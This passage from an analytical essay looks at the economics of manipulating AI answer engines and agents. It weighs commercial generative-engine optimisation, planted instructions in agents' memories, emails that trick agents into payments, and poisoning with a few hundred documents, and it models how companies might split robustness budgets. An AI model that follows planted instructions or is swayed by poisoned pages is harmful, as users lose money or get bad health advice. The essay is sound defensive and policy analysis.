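So far there is little sign of theft on this scale. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 prompts that tried to steal data. Perhaps few agents have access to enough money yet, or perhaps thieves prefer to send their instructions by email, where a web crawl can't find them.

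There are several possible substitutes for an advertising price:

- **Criminal market prices.** If stolen logins for accounts that hold $1,000 sell for $50 (an invented figure), buyers expect to extract at least 5% of the balance. But the price also falls when more logins are for sale, so a lower price can mean that theft is increasing.
- **Fraud losses.** These measure what victims lost, not what thieves kept, and they become available only after the thefts. Banks may also not record whether a person or an agent made the payment.
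- **Spending limits.** The company that runs the agent knows how many users have connected an account and how much the agent may spend without asking. It can calculate the largest possible theft before anyone attempts one.

The spending limit is the most useful for a forecast, because it exists as soon as the product does.

### Attackers who want mass harm

A few people might attack an AI system to kill or injure as many people as possible. The usual condition, p × G > c, can't predict these attacks because the attacker's gain has no value in money. Such an attacker will try if they can afford the attempt and think it might work. Past spending by sellers and thieves is almost no help in estimating how many people like this exist.

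Past attacks don't help much either. If a company has seen no attack of this kind in 12 quarters, the true chance could still be as high as 22% a quarter, since even at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 12 quarters. A forecaster would need about 300 quarters without an attack, or 75 years, to bring that limit down to 1%, and the technology will change in that time.

The cost and difficulty of an attack are easier to estimate. DFRLab cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents compromised a model with 13 billion parameters. At $1.08 each, publishing 250 documents would cost $270. That leaves out the harder work of getting them past a developer's filters, and an attacker would have to do much more than corrupt a model's output to cause mass harm. But a forecaster can list the steps an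 attack would need and watch for any that become much cheaper, which would give a warning but not an estimate of the number of attempts.

### Are most attacks commercial anyway?

A price-based forecast could be good enough if non-commercial attacks are rare, but whether they are rare depends on what counts as one attack. The Chinese marketing network that Tang and colleagues studied published 466,357 promotional articles in almost eight years, while Pravda published more than 13 times as many articles in 2025 alone. If each organisation behind the articles counts once, the commercial attacks outnumber Pravda's, because the Chinese network had hundreds of clients and Pravda seems to serve one cause. NewsGuard found that Pravda's articles spread 115 false claims in 2025, so its attempts that year could number 6.3 million, 115 or one, depending on whether the unit is the article, the claim or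 the organisation.

The number of attempted attacks is the right measure for some purposes, such as estimating how many bad pages a company's filter will have to catch, whatever their motive, but it is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a system faces 950 commercial attempts and 50 attempted thefts, and 4% of each kind succeed. If each successful commercial attack costs users $20 and each theft costs them $2,000, the commercial attacks cause $760 of harm and the thefts cause $4,000. A forecast that predicted every commercial attempt and no thefts would cover 95% of the attempts but miss 84% of the harm.

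### Prices arrive late

Markets also give late warning of new uses, because a product has no advertising prices until it sells advertising. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February 2026, almost a year after NewsGuard reported that chatbots were repeating Pravda's stories and nearly three years after Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection. A forecaster who waited for ChatGPT's advertising prices would have missed the start of both.

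A forecaster could use prices from an older product, such as Google's click prices for the same subject. This works reasonably well when the new product does the same job, but badly when it can do something new, such as remember instructions or spend money. The companies in Microsoft's study were planting instructions in assistants' memories even though nobody sold advertising there.

Other evidence can appear before advertisements do. Clock Tower X registered with the Justice Department in September 2025, five months before ChatGPT had advertisements, and its contract named chatbots as a target. Developers know even earlier what a new product will be able to do, so before release they can list what an outsider could gain from each new permission, including gains that no advertiser would pay for.

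## Should robustness spending follow the attacker's payoff or the severity of harm?

Once a company has forecast where people will try to manipulate its AI system, it needs to consider both the attacker's payoff and the severity of harm to decide how much to spend on protecting each kind of question. The payoff affects how many attempts there will be and how strong a defence must be to stop them, while the severity determines how much it is worth paying to stop them.

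### The case for following the payoff

Defending against attacks that nobody attempts wastes money, and people who attack for profit try only what they expect to make money from. For example, to catch the same share of the software flaws that attackers exploited, a company that chose what to fix by severity would have had to fix about eight times as many flaws as one that used the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely each flaw is to be exploited.

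Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explains why many possible attacks never happen. Even with two million criminals, the internet's two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Most people ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm. A criminal who wants money has to find a suitable victim, get past the defences and turn the access into cash. This is profitable only if the average gain, counting failed attempts, exceeds the cost of these steps.

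Turning a stolen bank password into cash is hard because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. The thief needs a "money mule" to receive the transfer and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed, and each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits these thefts more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain why stolen logins sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

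Finding victims can be just as hard. Suppose a thief writes a separate email to trick each user's AI agent into making a payment. One user in 10,000 has an agent worth robbing, and the thief needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The thief must then find a visible trait about 500 times as common among the good targets as among everyone else (0.05 divided by 0.0001), and few traits are that informative. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) similarly points out that a dog's name may occasionally unlock a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

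These constraints offer less protection to answer engines. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, and thinks everyone has to defend against scalable attacks. An attack placed on a web page that any answer engine can read is scalable. A company can more safely neglect attacks that need fresh effort for each victim, although language models have probably reduced that effort since Herley wrote. Even in this argument, the attacker's profit helps to identify which attacks will happen, and Herley suggests ranking them by their probable harm to the population.

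### The case for following severity

Robustness is meant to prevent harm, and an attacker's profit can be a poor measure of harm. A seller who earns a $40 commission on a decent office chair hurts the buyer much less than one who earns $40 on a fake cancer remedy.

Severity is also easier to estimate in advance than the number of attempts. A company knows how much its shopping agent can spend without asking, and it can work out what would happen if someone followed bad advice about a medicine. A forecast of attempts is much less certain. In the example about injury lawyers, it ranged from 375 to 6,000.

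Attackers can also make a forecast wrong by reacting to it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. The attacker picks the one in the middle. The attacks the experts thought most likely then have no chance of happening, although the harm each of the five attacks would do if it succeeded hasn't changed.

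The weakness of the case for spending by severity is that someone can always imagine a worse outcome. A company that spent only on preventing the worst outcomes would leave its users exposed to attacks that happen every day.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The expected loss from a class of queries is

attempts × success rate × harm per success

The attacker's payoff mainly affects the number of attempts, and severity is the harm each successful attack causes. Spending on robustness reduces the success rate, which setting the budget by payoff or by severity leaves out.

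Suppose a company has 6 units of effort to divide between defending shopping questions and health questions. Putting x units into either type cuts the attack success rate for that type to e^(−x), so each unit prevents about 63% of the remaining successes. Attackers make 1,000 attempts on shopping questions, and each success costs users $20. They make 100 attempts on health questions, and each success costs users $2,000. With no defence, every attempt succeeds, and users lose $20,000 on shopping and $200,000 on health.

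| How the company divides 6 units | Units for shopping | Units for health | Shopping loss | Health loss | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to attempts | 5.45 | 0.55 | $86 | $115,900 | $116,000 |
| In proportion to severity | 0.06 | 5.94 | $18,850 | $530 | $19,400 |
| In proportion to attempts × severity | 0.55 | 5.45 | $11,600 | $860 | $12,400 |
| Equally | 3 | 3 | $1,000 | $9,960 | $11,000 |
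| To minimise the total | 1.85 | 4.15 | $3,150 | $3,150 | $6,300 |

To find the minimum, the company should move effort from one class to the other until a little more would prevent the same loss in both. With this success curve, the loss that a little more effort prevents is proportional to the loss that remains, so the remaining losses must be equal:

20,000 × e^(−x) = 200,000 × e^(−y), with x + y = 6

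This gives y − x = ln 10, or about 2.30, so x = 1.85 and y = 4.15. If the company had fewer than 2.30 units, it would do best to spend them all on health.

Allocating the budget by severity does much better here than allocating it by attempts only because harm differs between the two classes by a factor of 100, while attempts differ by a factor of 10. If health questions attracted one attempt instead of 100, allocating by attempts would leave losses of about $2,000, while allocating by severity would leave about $18,900.

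The exponential curve has some theoretical support. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a company that repeatedly tests its system and repairs what it finds. If each round has at least a 5% chance of finding a given attack, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them, the chance that the attack still works after t rounds is at most 0.95^t, or about 10% after 45 rounds. But this bound covers a single attack, and if new attacks keep becoming possible, some can work at all times even if the company eventually fixes each one. Manipulators can always write new text, so the real curve probably flattens sooner than e^(−x).

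### Why a risk score is a poor budget

One possible compromise is to multiply the three factors. American agencies did something similar when they set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism, using the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises the formula because the numbers can be subjective and ambiguous, the risks can't simply be added together, and it ignores correlations between its three parts.

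The correlation problem can easily arise with AI attacks. In a simple example, half of all attempts are crude and succeed 2% of the time, and each success does $10 of harm. The other half are skilful and succeed 30% of the time, and each success does $1,000 of harm. The average success rate is 16% and the average of the two harms is $505, so the formula gives about $81 per attempt. The true figure is about $150, because skilful attempts account for nearly all the successes. A forecaster can avoid this error by averaging harm over successful attacks, not all attempts.

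Cox also argues that a defender can't determine from the scores how to allocate resources. In the table, for example, one company correctly identified health as ten times as risky and divided its budget in proportion to attempts × severity, but it did worse than the company that split its budget equally. To allocate a budget well, a defender needs to know how much loss another dollar would prevent, and a score only measures how much loss there is.

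Cox recommends a two-step calculation instead of scores. The defender works out how an attacker would best respond to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leads to the best result after that response.

### When attackers can give up

The budget example kept the number of attempts fixed, but attackers can give up once their chance of success falls below the deterrence threshold, c/G (the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success).

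Suppose an attempt costs $10 in both classes, and a success earns the attacker $200 in shopping and $100 in health. Attacks stop being profitable once their success rate falls below c/G, which is 5% for shopping and 10% for health. Reaching that rate takes ln(G/c) units, or 3.00 for shopping and 2.30 for health. The company has 6 units, and slightly more than 5.30 would deter everyone. The division that had looked best, 1.85 units for shopping and 4.15 for health, would deter health attackers with nearly two units more than necessary. But shopping attacks would still have a 16% chance of success, so they would continue and cost users $3,150. If the company knew both groups' payoffs, it could prevent that loss too.

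Severity doesn't appear in ln(G/c). If the gain doubles, deterrence takes another 0.69 units, whether a success would waste someone's afternoon or put them in hospital. But severity does affect whether those units are worth buying. If the company has no fixed budget and pays $4,000 per unit, it should choose as follows:

- **Health.** Deterrence costs about $9,200 and prevents a loss of $200,000, so the company should buy it.
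- **Shopping.** Deterrence costs about $12,000. Alternatively, the company could spend $6,400 on 1.61 units and accept a remaining loss of $4,000, for a total of $10,400. It should choose this partial defence, although shopping attackers have more to gain.

If a unit cost more than $20,000, the company should spend nothing on shopping at all.

Majumdar and Chavan also find that a defender can do best by leaving attackers undeterred. In their model, a company can pay to find weaknesses before attackers do or to repair damage faster after an attack, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for weaknesses. Depending on the costs, the company should fund both, one or neither. They credit an earlier model by Ebel and Mitra with distinguishing the investment that deters an attack from the investment that is best for the defender.

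Real attackers don't all stop at the same threshold, since their gains and costs differ. The earlier formula for the number of attempts on a query when anyone can enter, m = p × G/c, gives a smoother result. With H for severity, the expected loss is

m × p × H = p² × G × H/c

Halving the success rate cuts this loss to a quarter, because half as many people try and each attempt is half as likely to succeed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the same squared relationship in a model of an attacker who invests in its capabilities over time. In a numerical example, stronger prevention cuts the attacker's investment by 98%, and half the benefit of a little more prevention comes from discouraging that investment. The example checks the model's mathematics and isn't evidence about how real attackers behave.

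The p² formula gives payoff and severity equal weight. A query where the attacker gains $4,000 and users lose $20 should get the same protection as one where the attacker gains $40 and users lose $2,000, if attempts cost the same and succeed equally often. This is the best simple argument for combining the two rules, but it depends on free entry, because a larger G can't attract a fourth seller if only three exist.

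It also depends on the company being able to deter attackers on its own. An attacker can still profit from a malicious public web page if it fools other answer engines, so one company's spending may hardly change the number of attempts. The company should then treat that number as fixed, as in the first example. Deterrence is more realistic when an attack works on only one system, as with a malicious tool description written for one company's assistant.

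### How much to spend in total

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) is the standard starting point for setting a total budget. It models a firm that would lose λ dollars in a breach. An attack occurs with probability t and, without added protection, succeeds with probability v, so the expected loss is v × t × λ. Spending z dollars on protection lowers the probability of success to S(z, v). The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

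"The Economics of Information Security Investment" analyses two families of curves for S, the probability that an attack succeeds at a given level of investment. In both, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the investment. For one curve, if an attack is certain to succeed without protection and would cause a $400,000 loss, the best investment is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. If the chance of success without protection is 50%, the best investment is about $41,400, or 21% of the $200,000 expected loss.

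The curve in the budget example makes it easy to see where 1/e comes from. Let A be the expected loss without protection and let each unit cost u. The company should buy ln(A/u) units. The fraction of A that it spends is therefore

ln(A/u) ÷ (A/u)

The share of the expected loss that the company spends is largest when A/u = e, at 1/e, or about 37%. For shopping, A/u is 5 and the share is 32%. For health, A/u is 50 and the share is only 8% if attempts are fixed. So a large expected loss justifies a larger budget but a smaller share of the loss.

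Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit depends on the assumptions that a firm can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed cost and that the number of attacks doesn't depend on its defences. They left open whether the limit holds for other curves. In a paper described in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006), Jan Willemson showed that relaxing one of the assumptions can justify spending up to 100% of the expected loss.

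Deterrence can also justify spending more than the 37% limit. If the threshold for shopping were 10% instead of 5%, deterring those attackers would cost $9,200, which is 46% of the $20,000 loss but still cheaper than the $10,400 total for partial defence. A company that treated 37% as a ceiling would stop just short of deterring them.

Gordon and Loeb's other result is useful for deciding which questions to protect. In one of their two families of curves, the firm should spend nothing on its most vulnerable information, because each dollar reduces the risk so little. The same could be true of questions to AI systems that reputable sources have barely covered. If the only pages about a product come from its seller, improving the model's judgement may achieve very little, and it would be cheaper to warn the user that there is no independent evidence.

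### Defending several targets at once

Attackers who can't profit from one target may move to another. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, model a defender who protects several places and an attacker who then chooses one to attack. Bier (2005) describes the assumptions in a report with the same title. The attacker and defender may value each place differently, and the defender doesn't know the attacker's values. The attacker chooses the place where its value to them times their chance of success is highest.

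When the model is applied to AI, a budget based on the attacker's payoff can backfire. Suppose a GEO firm has time for one campaign. A shopping campaign earns it $1,000 if it succeeds and costs users $2,000, while a health campaign earns it $800 and costs users $50,000. Both succeed half the time, so the firm chooses shopping, and users lose $1,000 on average. The company running the answer engine sees that shopping is under attack and cuts the success rate there to 30%. The firm now expects $300 from shopping and $400 from health, so it switches to health, and users' expected loss rises to $25,000.

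The company could prevent this by also cutting the success rate of attacks on health questions to below 37.5%. Bier concludes that a target can be too secure. If the company can't improve its defence of health questions, it may be better off leaving shopping somewhat easier to manipulate. Occasional small attacks might be a sign that the defence is working.

This danger is smaller for many sellers in this market. An office chair manufacturer can't switch to selling diet pills when attacks that promote chairs become harder. GEO firms, affiliates and scammers can switch products more easily, so a company should worry most about deflecting them.

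Bier also finds that defending targets one by one becomes hopeless as their number grows. With 10,000 equally attractive targets, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked, but protecting each one still costs the same. Curating sources by hand for every shopping query would have this problem, whereas training a model to check sellers' claims protects every query at once. A paper summarised by Schneier on Security (2008) similarly argues that protection against terrorism makes sense only when it is feasible for a whole class of targets and an attack would have very large consequences.

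The best defence also depends on what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox give an example with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Since B looks more likely to succeed, a conventional analysis would defend only against B, which saves 540,000 lives on average if there is a 60% chance that the attacker chooses B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and tries A when B won't, defending against both saves 576,000.

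Manipulators of AI systems can do this kind of research very cheaply, for example by asking a chatbot the same question a hundred times or testing a page on an open model before publishing it. A defender should therefore trust its prediction of the most attractive target less, and spread its spending more widely than the prediction alone would justify.

In Bier's model, the defender should announce what it has protected, because attackers who can see the defences will choose less damaging targets or give up. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) describes a dilemma for defenders who know their own weaknesses better than attackers do. Extra spending on a weak site can protect it, but can also reveal that it is weak. If a company announced special protection for questions about weight-loss drugs, sellers might conclude that those answers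 had been easy to change. The announcement makes more sense once the protection works well enough that sellers who test it would fail to change the answers.

### When gain and harm are the same

The two rules rank targets the same way when the attacker gains what the victim loses. If a thief takes $300 from a user's account and keeps all of it, G and H are both $300. The rules also agree if thieves keep only half of what they take, as long as that fraction is the same for every target. In these cases, a company could estimate severity from the attacker's gain, but it would still have to consider how many attempts to expect and what each defence costs.

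Email spam shows that an attacker's gain can be much smaller than the harm done. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. A defender who used the spammers' revenue to estimate the harm would therefore have underestimated it by a factor of about 100.

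The ratio of 100 is approximate. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a commentary on the paper, gives spammers' benefits as about $300 million, which would make the ratio about 67. Comparing $20 billion in U.S. costs with worldwide revenue makes the ratio too low, as does using revenue instead of profit. But the costs include technology as well as users' time, so Rao and Reiley count some of the money spent on fighting spam as harm. They note that the total would have been much higher without that spending.

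Ranking by payoff is misleading when the ratio of harm to gain varies between classes, as it also does in the budget example. The ratio is 0.1 for shopping ($20 of harm for a gain of $200) and 20 for health ($2,000 for $100), so payoff ranks shopping first while severity ranks health first. If the ratio were 100 for every class, both rankings would be the same.

For shopping, the ratio also depends on whose losses count. If a manipulated answer leads someone to buy a chair that is just as good and costs the same, the buyer loses nothing, but an honest rival may lose the $40 of profit that the manipulator gains. If the rival's loss counts, harm equals the manipulator's gain, and payoff becomes a reasonable guide. An economist might instead treat the $40 as a transfer between sellers and count only the money both spend competing for the recommendation as a loss. In Tullock's model, that spending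 can be a large part of the recommendation's value. A company could defend any of these definitions, but it needs to choose one before comparing shopping with health.

### Who bears the loss?

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model counts only its own losses. When a chatbot recommends a fake shop, the user loses money, while the company that runs the chatbot loses at most some trust and customers.

In the health questions example, successful attacks would cost users $200,000 and a unit of defence costs $4,000. If the company had to pay for all of that harm, it would buy deterrence for $9,200. If it bears only 5%, its expected loss is $10,000. Its cheapest choice is then to buy 0.92 units for about $3,700 and accept $4,000 of losses, for a total of $7,700. Attacks still succeed 40% of the time and cost $80,000, of which other people pay $76,000. Spending another $5,500 would prevent all of this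 harm, but the company has no financial reason to do so.

A company that responds mainly to bad publicity will also overprotect questions where manipulation is easy to notice. If ChatGPT's top deodorant recommendation is a made-up product, a journalist can easily demonstrate it and embarrass the company, but someone who takes a useless supplement for a year may never learn that a seller influenced the advice. Making companies pay for a share of users' losses would correct this imbalance only for harms that users can detect and trace to an answer.

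One company's defences also affect the others. In Bier's model, separate defenders spend too much in total because each benefits from pushing the attacker towards someone else. That could happen with attacks written for a single assistant, since the attacker can choose another one. But companies will tend to spend too little on defending against manipulative public web pages, because the company that pays for an improvement receives only part of the benefit. If one engine is no longer affected by these pages, each page earns less and some sellers give up, so users of every engine benefit.

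*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* found a similar effect with Lojack, a hidden car-tracking device. A visible lock may send a thief to the next car, but thieves can't tell which cars have a Lojack, so the device doesn't make a particular car less likely to be stolen. But its presence in a city was associated with a sharp fall in overall car theft, so people who had not bought one benefited too. An owner who considered only their own car would undervalue it. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a manipulator can test an engine's defences more easily than a thief can test for a Lojack.

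### A minimum level of protection against catastrophe

Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses. Their firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion as equally bad. Few people would accept that if the larger loss could destroy the company or kill many people. The probability of a catastrophic loss is also much harder to estimate, because some attackers have no commercial motive and no market price reflects their plans.

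A company could first give its most dangerous functions a minimum level of protection, then divide the rest of its budget according to expected loss. In the example with fixed attempts, reserving 1 of the 6 units for that minimum would raise the expected losses from shopping and health from $6,300 to $10,400. The reserved unit would cut a catastrophic attack's chance of success by 63%. If such an attack would do $1 billion of harm, the unit pays for itself when the chance of an attempt is above about 1 in 155,000 per period. As the earlier calculation showed, nobody can estimate a probability that small from past attacks.

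For cases like this, Brown and Cox recommend that the defender list all the probabilities consistent with what it knows, rather than choose one, and then pick the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In their example with attacks A and B, concentrating on either one results in a million deaths if the other succeeds, while splitting the defence limits the deaths to 200,000. The method protects against being badly wrong about the attacker, but it gives a worse result if the original prediction was right.

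A guaranteed minimum is risky because everything may come to qualify for one. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of terrorism preparedness grant money, so about 40% of the money was shared equally regardless of risk. Bier quotes critics who complained that Wyoming received more per person than New York. A separate programme for the highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Product teams inside an AI company could compete for protected budgets in the same way, each with its own disaster scenario.

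Worst-case reasoning can justify any amount of spending if the imagined harm is severe enough. A company would therefore need funding criteria that don't depend on severity alone. It could require a specific sequence of steps by which manipulating the system would lead to mass harm, evidence that the system can perform its part, and a defence that blocks the whole class of attacks. An assistant that can operate laboratory equipment might meet those criteria, but a chatbot that recommends deodorant would not, however much sellers pay for a click.

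## Does it work better to strengthen the model or to reduce the payoff?

A defender can make manipulation less attractive by lowering its chance of success (p), raising the attacker's cost or expected penalty (c), or reducing the gain from a success (G). Under the free-entry formula, users lose p² × G × H/c, so halving p cuts the loss to a quarter, while halving G or doubling c only halves it. That seems to favour strengthening the model.

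Strengthening the model has less of an advantage when one web page can reach several answer engines. Suppose four engines are equally easy to manipulate and equally valuable to sellers. If one of them halves its p, sellers' total expected gain falls by an eighth, and so does the number of attempts. That engine's users lose 56% less, but losses across all four engines fall by only 23%. Halving G everywhere instead, for example by making it harder for sellers to collect payment, reduces losses by 50% on every engine. At equal cost, a company that cares only about its own users would slightly prefer the stronger model, while a regulator would prefer to reduce G.

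### Can a partial defence backfire?

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) finds that lowering p can encourage attacks. In each period of Hu's model, two identical sellers share a market worth 1, and each decides whether to attack.

- If neither attacks, each gets 1/2.
- If only one attacks, it pays c and takes the whole market with probability p. If it fails, they split the market. The attacker expects 1/2 + p/2 − c.
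- If both attack and one succeeds, the successful one takes everything. If both succeed, the quality of the answers suffers, users trust them less, and the market shrinks to β, which the sellers split. Each expects 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c.

A seller gains by attacking once, but both do better if neither ever attacks. Hu first assumes that a single attack ends the truce and that both sellers attack forever afterwards. Restraint then depends on the sellers' discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar they will earn next period. They refrain only if

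δ ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

Suppose c = 0.1p and β = 0.2, so two successful attacks destroy 80% of the market. When p is 0.9, the seller that attacks first gains 0.36 immediately and loses 0.414 in every later period, so it refrains only if its discount factor is at least about 0.47. If a defence cuts p to 0.3, the immediate gain falls to 0.12 and the later loss to 0.066, which raises the required discount factor to about 0.65. The loss falls to less than a sixth of its earlier value while the gain falls only to a third, mainly because the market shrinks only when both attacks succeed. A seller that values next period's dollar at 55 cents would therefore refrain at p = 0.9 but attack once the defence had cut p to 0.3.

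The table shows how the required discount factor changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Two successful attacks do not shrink the market (β = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The rival retaliates once and then forgives | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| An attack costs 0.1 whatever its chance of success | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| An attack costs 0.014 whatever its chance of success | 0.56 | 0.73 |

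The backfire disappears in three of the four variations. A fixed cost is more realistic than one proportional to p, because a seller pays a GEO vendor the same amount whether or not the posts work. But the backfire can return when the fixed cost is small, as in the last row, which corresponds to a $14 package in a market worth $1,000 per period. Even then, a defence works if it pushes p below 2.8%, the deterrence threshold here, because an attack then loses money and patience no longer matters.

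The assumption of identical sellers also matters. If one seller succeeds 90% of the time and the other 30%, with costs still a tenth of p, the stronger seller would need a discount factor of about 1.4 to refrain from attacking, which is impossible for anyone who prefers money sooner. The stronger seller does better when both attack than when neither does, so the two have no truce that a defence could break.

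Hu finds that sellers can refrain from attacking more easily when many would attack at once, because they would split the gain. But a seller deciding whether to break a truce would usually be the first attacker, and it could take customers from everyone else. With ten sellers and p = 0.3, the same payoffs imply that a seller needs a discount factor of about 0.89 to refrain if it would attack alone, compared with 0.65 if two would attack.

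In Hu's model, sellers also see each other's actions after every period. Real sellers see only rankings and citations, so a brand that drops out of an answer can't easily tell whether a rival attacked or the provider updated its AI model. Hu acknowledges this and treats perfect observation as the condition most favorable to restraint.

There is little sign that sellers in the markets researchers have studied are jointly holding back from attacks. Where sellers are already attacking, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.3 in Hu's model cuts the expected number of successes from 1.8 per period to 0.6. If a period is a month, an established company probably has a discount factor of about 0.99, so it would meet either condition. Strengthening the model could backfire with a small group of sellers who are impatient but still restrained, but that is a poor reason to leave a model easy to manipulate.

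Hu also describes "futile defense regions", where limiting the success rate p has no effect because attackers would choose a lower rate anyway. With a discount factor of 0.6 and the other numbers from the example, the preferred rate is about 0.21, so a limit of 0.3 changes nothing. However, the calculation uses the same p for both sellers, so a seller who chooses a weak attack faces equally weak retaliation. A real rival would have no reason to limit its retaliation in this way.

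### Making attempts more expensive

In Hu's model, a cost that sellers pay repeatedly deters them better than one they pay once. If c is a one-time cost, the minimum discount factor at which sellers refrain from manipulation rises from 0.65 to 0.77 at p = 0.3, so fewer of them refrain. A forum would therefore discourage more manipulation by making sellers keep replacing their accounts than by charging the same amount once at registration.

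An experiment with fake Twitter accounts shows how hard it is to keep attackers' costs high. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 accounts from 27 merchants, then trained software to recognise accounts that came from the same source. According to slides on the website of ICIR, an internet research centre, Twitter used the results to detect millions of accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later this had fallen to 50%.

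The merchants kept their prices at roughly 4 cents per account. The purge therefore raised the cost of each working account tenfold, to about 42 cents, but two weeks later it had fallen to about 8 cents.

Penalties reduce attempts more when each attempt is cheap, provided the seller has something to lose. If an attempt costs $14, a 1% chance of losing $1,400 doubles the total expected cost and halves the number of attempts under free entry. The same penalty would reduce the number of $200 attempts by only about 7%.

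### Stopping the payments

The best evidence on reducing the payoff comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected three months of spam data and made more than 100 purchases from the sites it advertised. They found that a handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that spammers advertised. The researchers' ICIR project page reports that one bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60% of their purchases.

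The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse payments to banks known to work with spammers. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* notes that this raises civil liberties concerns, but that similar restrictions already applied to online gambling.

Banks and brand owners soon gave the researchers a chance to test the idea. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years. These programmes processed the payments and delivered the goods, while independent spammers found customers for a commission, typically 40% of each drug sale. Companies whose products the programmes copied began to attack them through the payment system:

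1. The brand owner buys a counterfeit product from the site.
2. The card network traces the payment to the seller's bank.
3. The network tells the bank to deal with the account or face fines.

Visa also tightened its rules in June 2011. It classified online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that signed up new high-risk merchants to have at least $100 million in equity capital.

McCoy and colleagues explain that a seller can replace a suspended domain in minutes for a few dollars, but may need weeks to find another bank. Banks also commonly keep 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A programme that takes in $1 million a month could have $600,000 at stake when its account closes. The closure therefore reduces the gain from future sales and imposes a penalty.

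A focused campaign against counterfeit software "decimated" sales by credit card. Less careful action against pharmacies had weaker effects. Some programmes closed, some moved to riskier payment methods, and some completed fewer orders. Leontiadis and colleagues found that pages redirecting to illegal pharmacies still became more common in search results until late 2012. Those pharmacies may not have been the ones that lost their banks, but the increase suggests that lower sales don't necessarily mean fewer attempts.

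Blocking payments could work against the fake Russell & Bromley shops, which need to charge customers' cards, and perhaps against sellers of grey-market peptides. It would not stop most of the GEO in Tang and colleagues' study, because a bank has no reason to drop a company that sells ordinary bicycles. In those cases, merchants and affiliate networks control the money, and they could withhold commissions from affiliates they catch manipulating answers. An AI company that handles the checkout could also hold back part of a new seller's revenue until customers have had time to complain.

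### Citing a page without recommending its owner

An answer engine can also reduce the payoff by making a citation worth less. Many software companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray checked Google's AI Overviews for 100 queries such as "best help desk software" on three dates between April and June 2026. The answers cited such lists 323 times, and in 224 of those (69%) they didn't recommend the company that wrote the list.

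For example, Google cited a list in which Pylon ranked its own help desk software first, but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which were also on the list. Ray cites a Pew Research Center finding that users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits, so a citation without a recommendation probably earns Pylon very little.

Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that by October the proportion left out had risen to 83% and citations of self-ranking lists had fallen by 38%. If the two measurements are comparable, the number of answers that both cited a list and recommended its owner fell by about two-thirds. For every 100 citations in spring, 31 came with a recommendation, compared with about 11 of the 62 that would have remained in autumn.

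The data don't establish Ray's suggestion that the lists may act as votes for competitors. Zendesk would probably have been recommended anyway, and a little-known company might have been left out with or without a list. The recommended brands also had more links and mentions elsewhere on the web, which fits Chu and Hou's finding that models return to the familiar brand when everyone makes the same claims. Ray consults for companies that Google has demoted, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

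Reducing the gain this way also hurts honest newcomers. If an engine relies only on what other sites write about a company, new companies with good products will struggle to get recommended. Sellers also have more reason to plant praise on other people's sites, where an engine can't easily tell that the seller wrote it.

### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam, which already covered attempts to manipulate rankings, according to the trade site Search Engine Land. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) explains that this clarified existing rules rather than introducing new ones. On the same day, Google announced a guide to the kinds of optimisation it encourages for its AI features.

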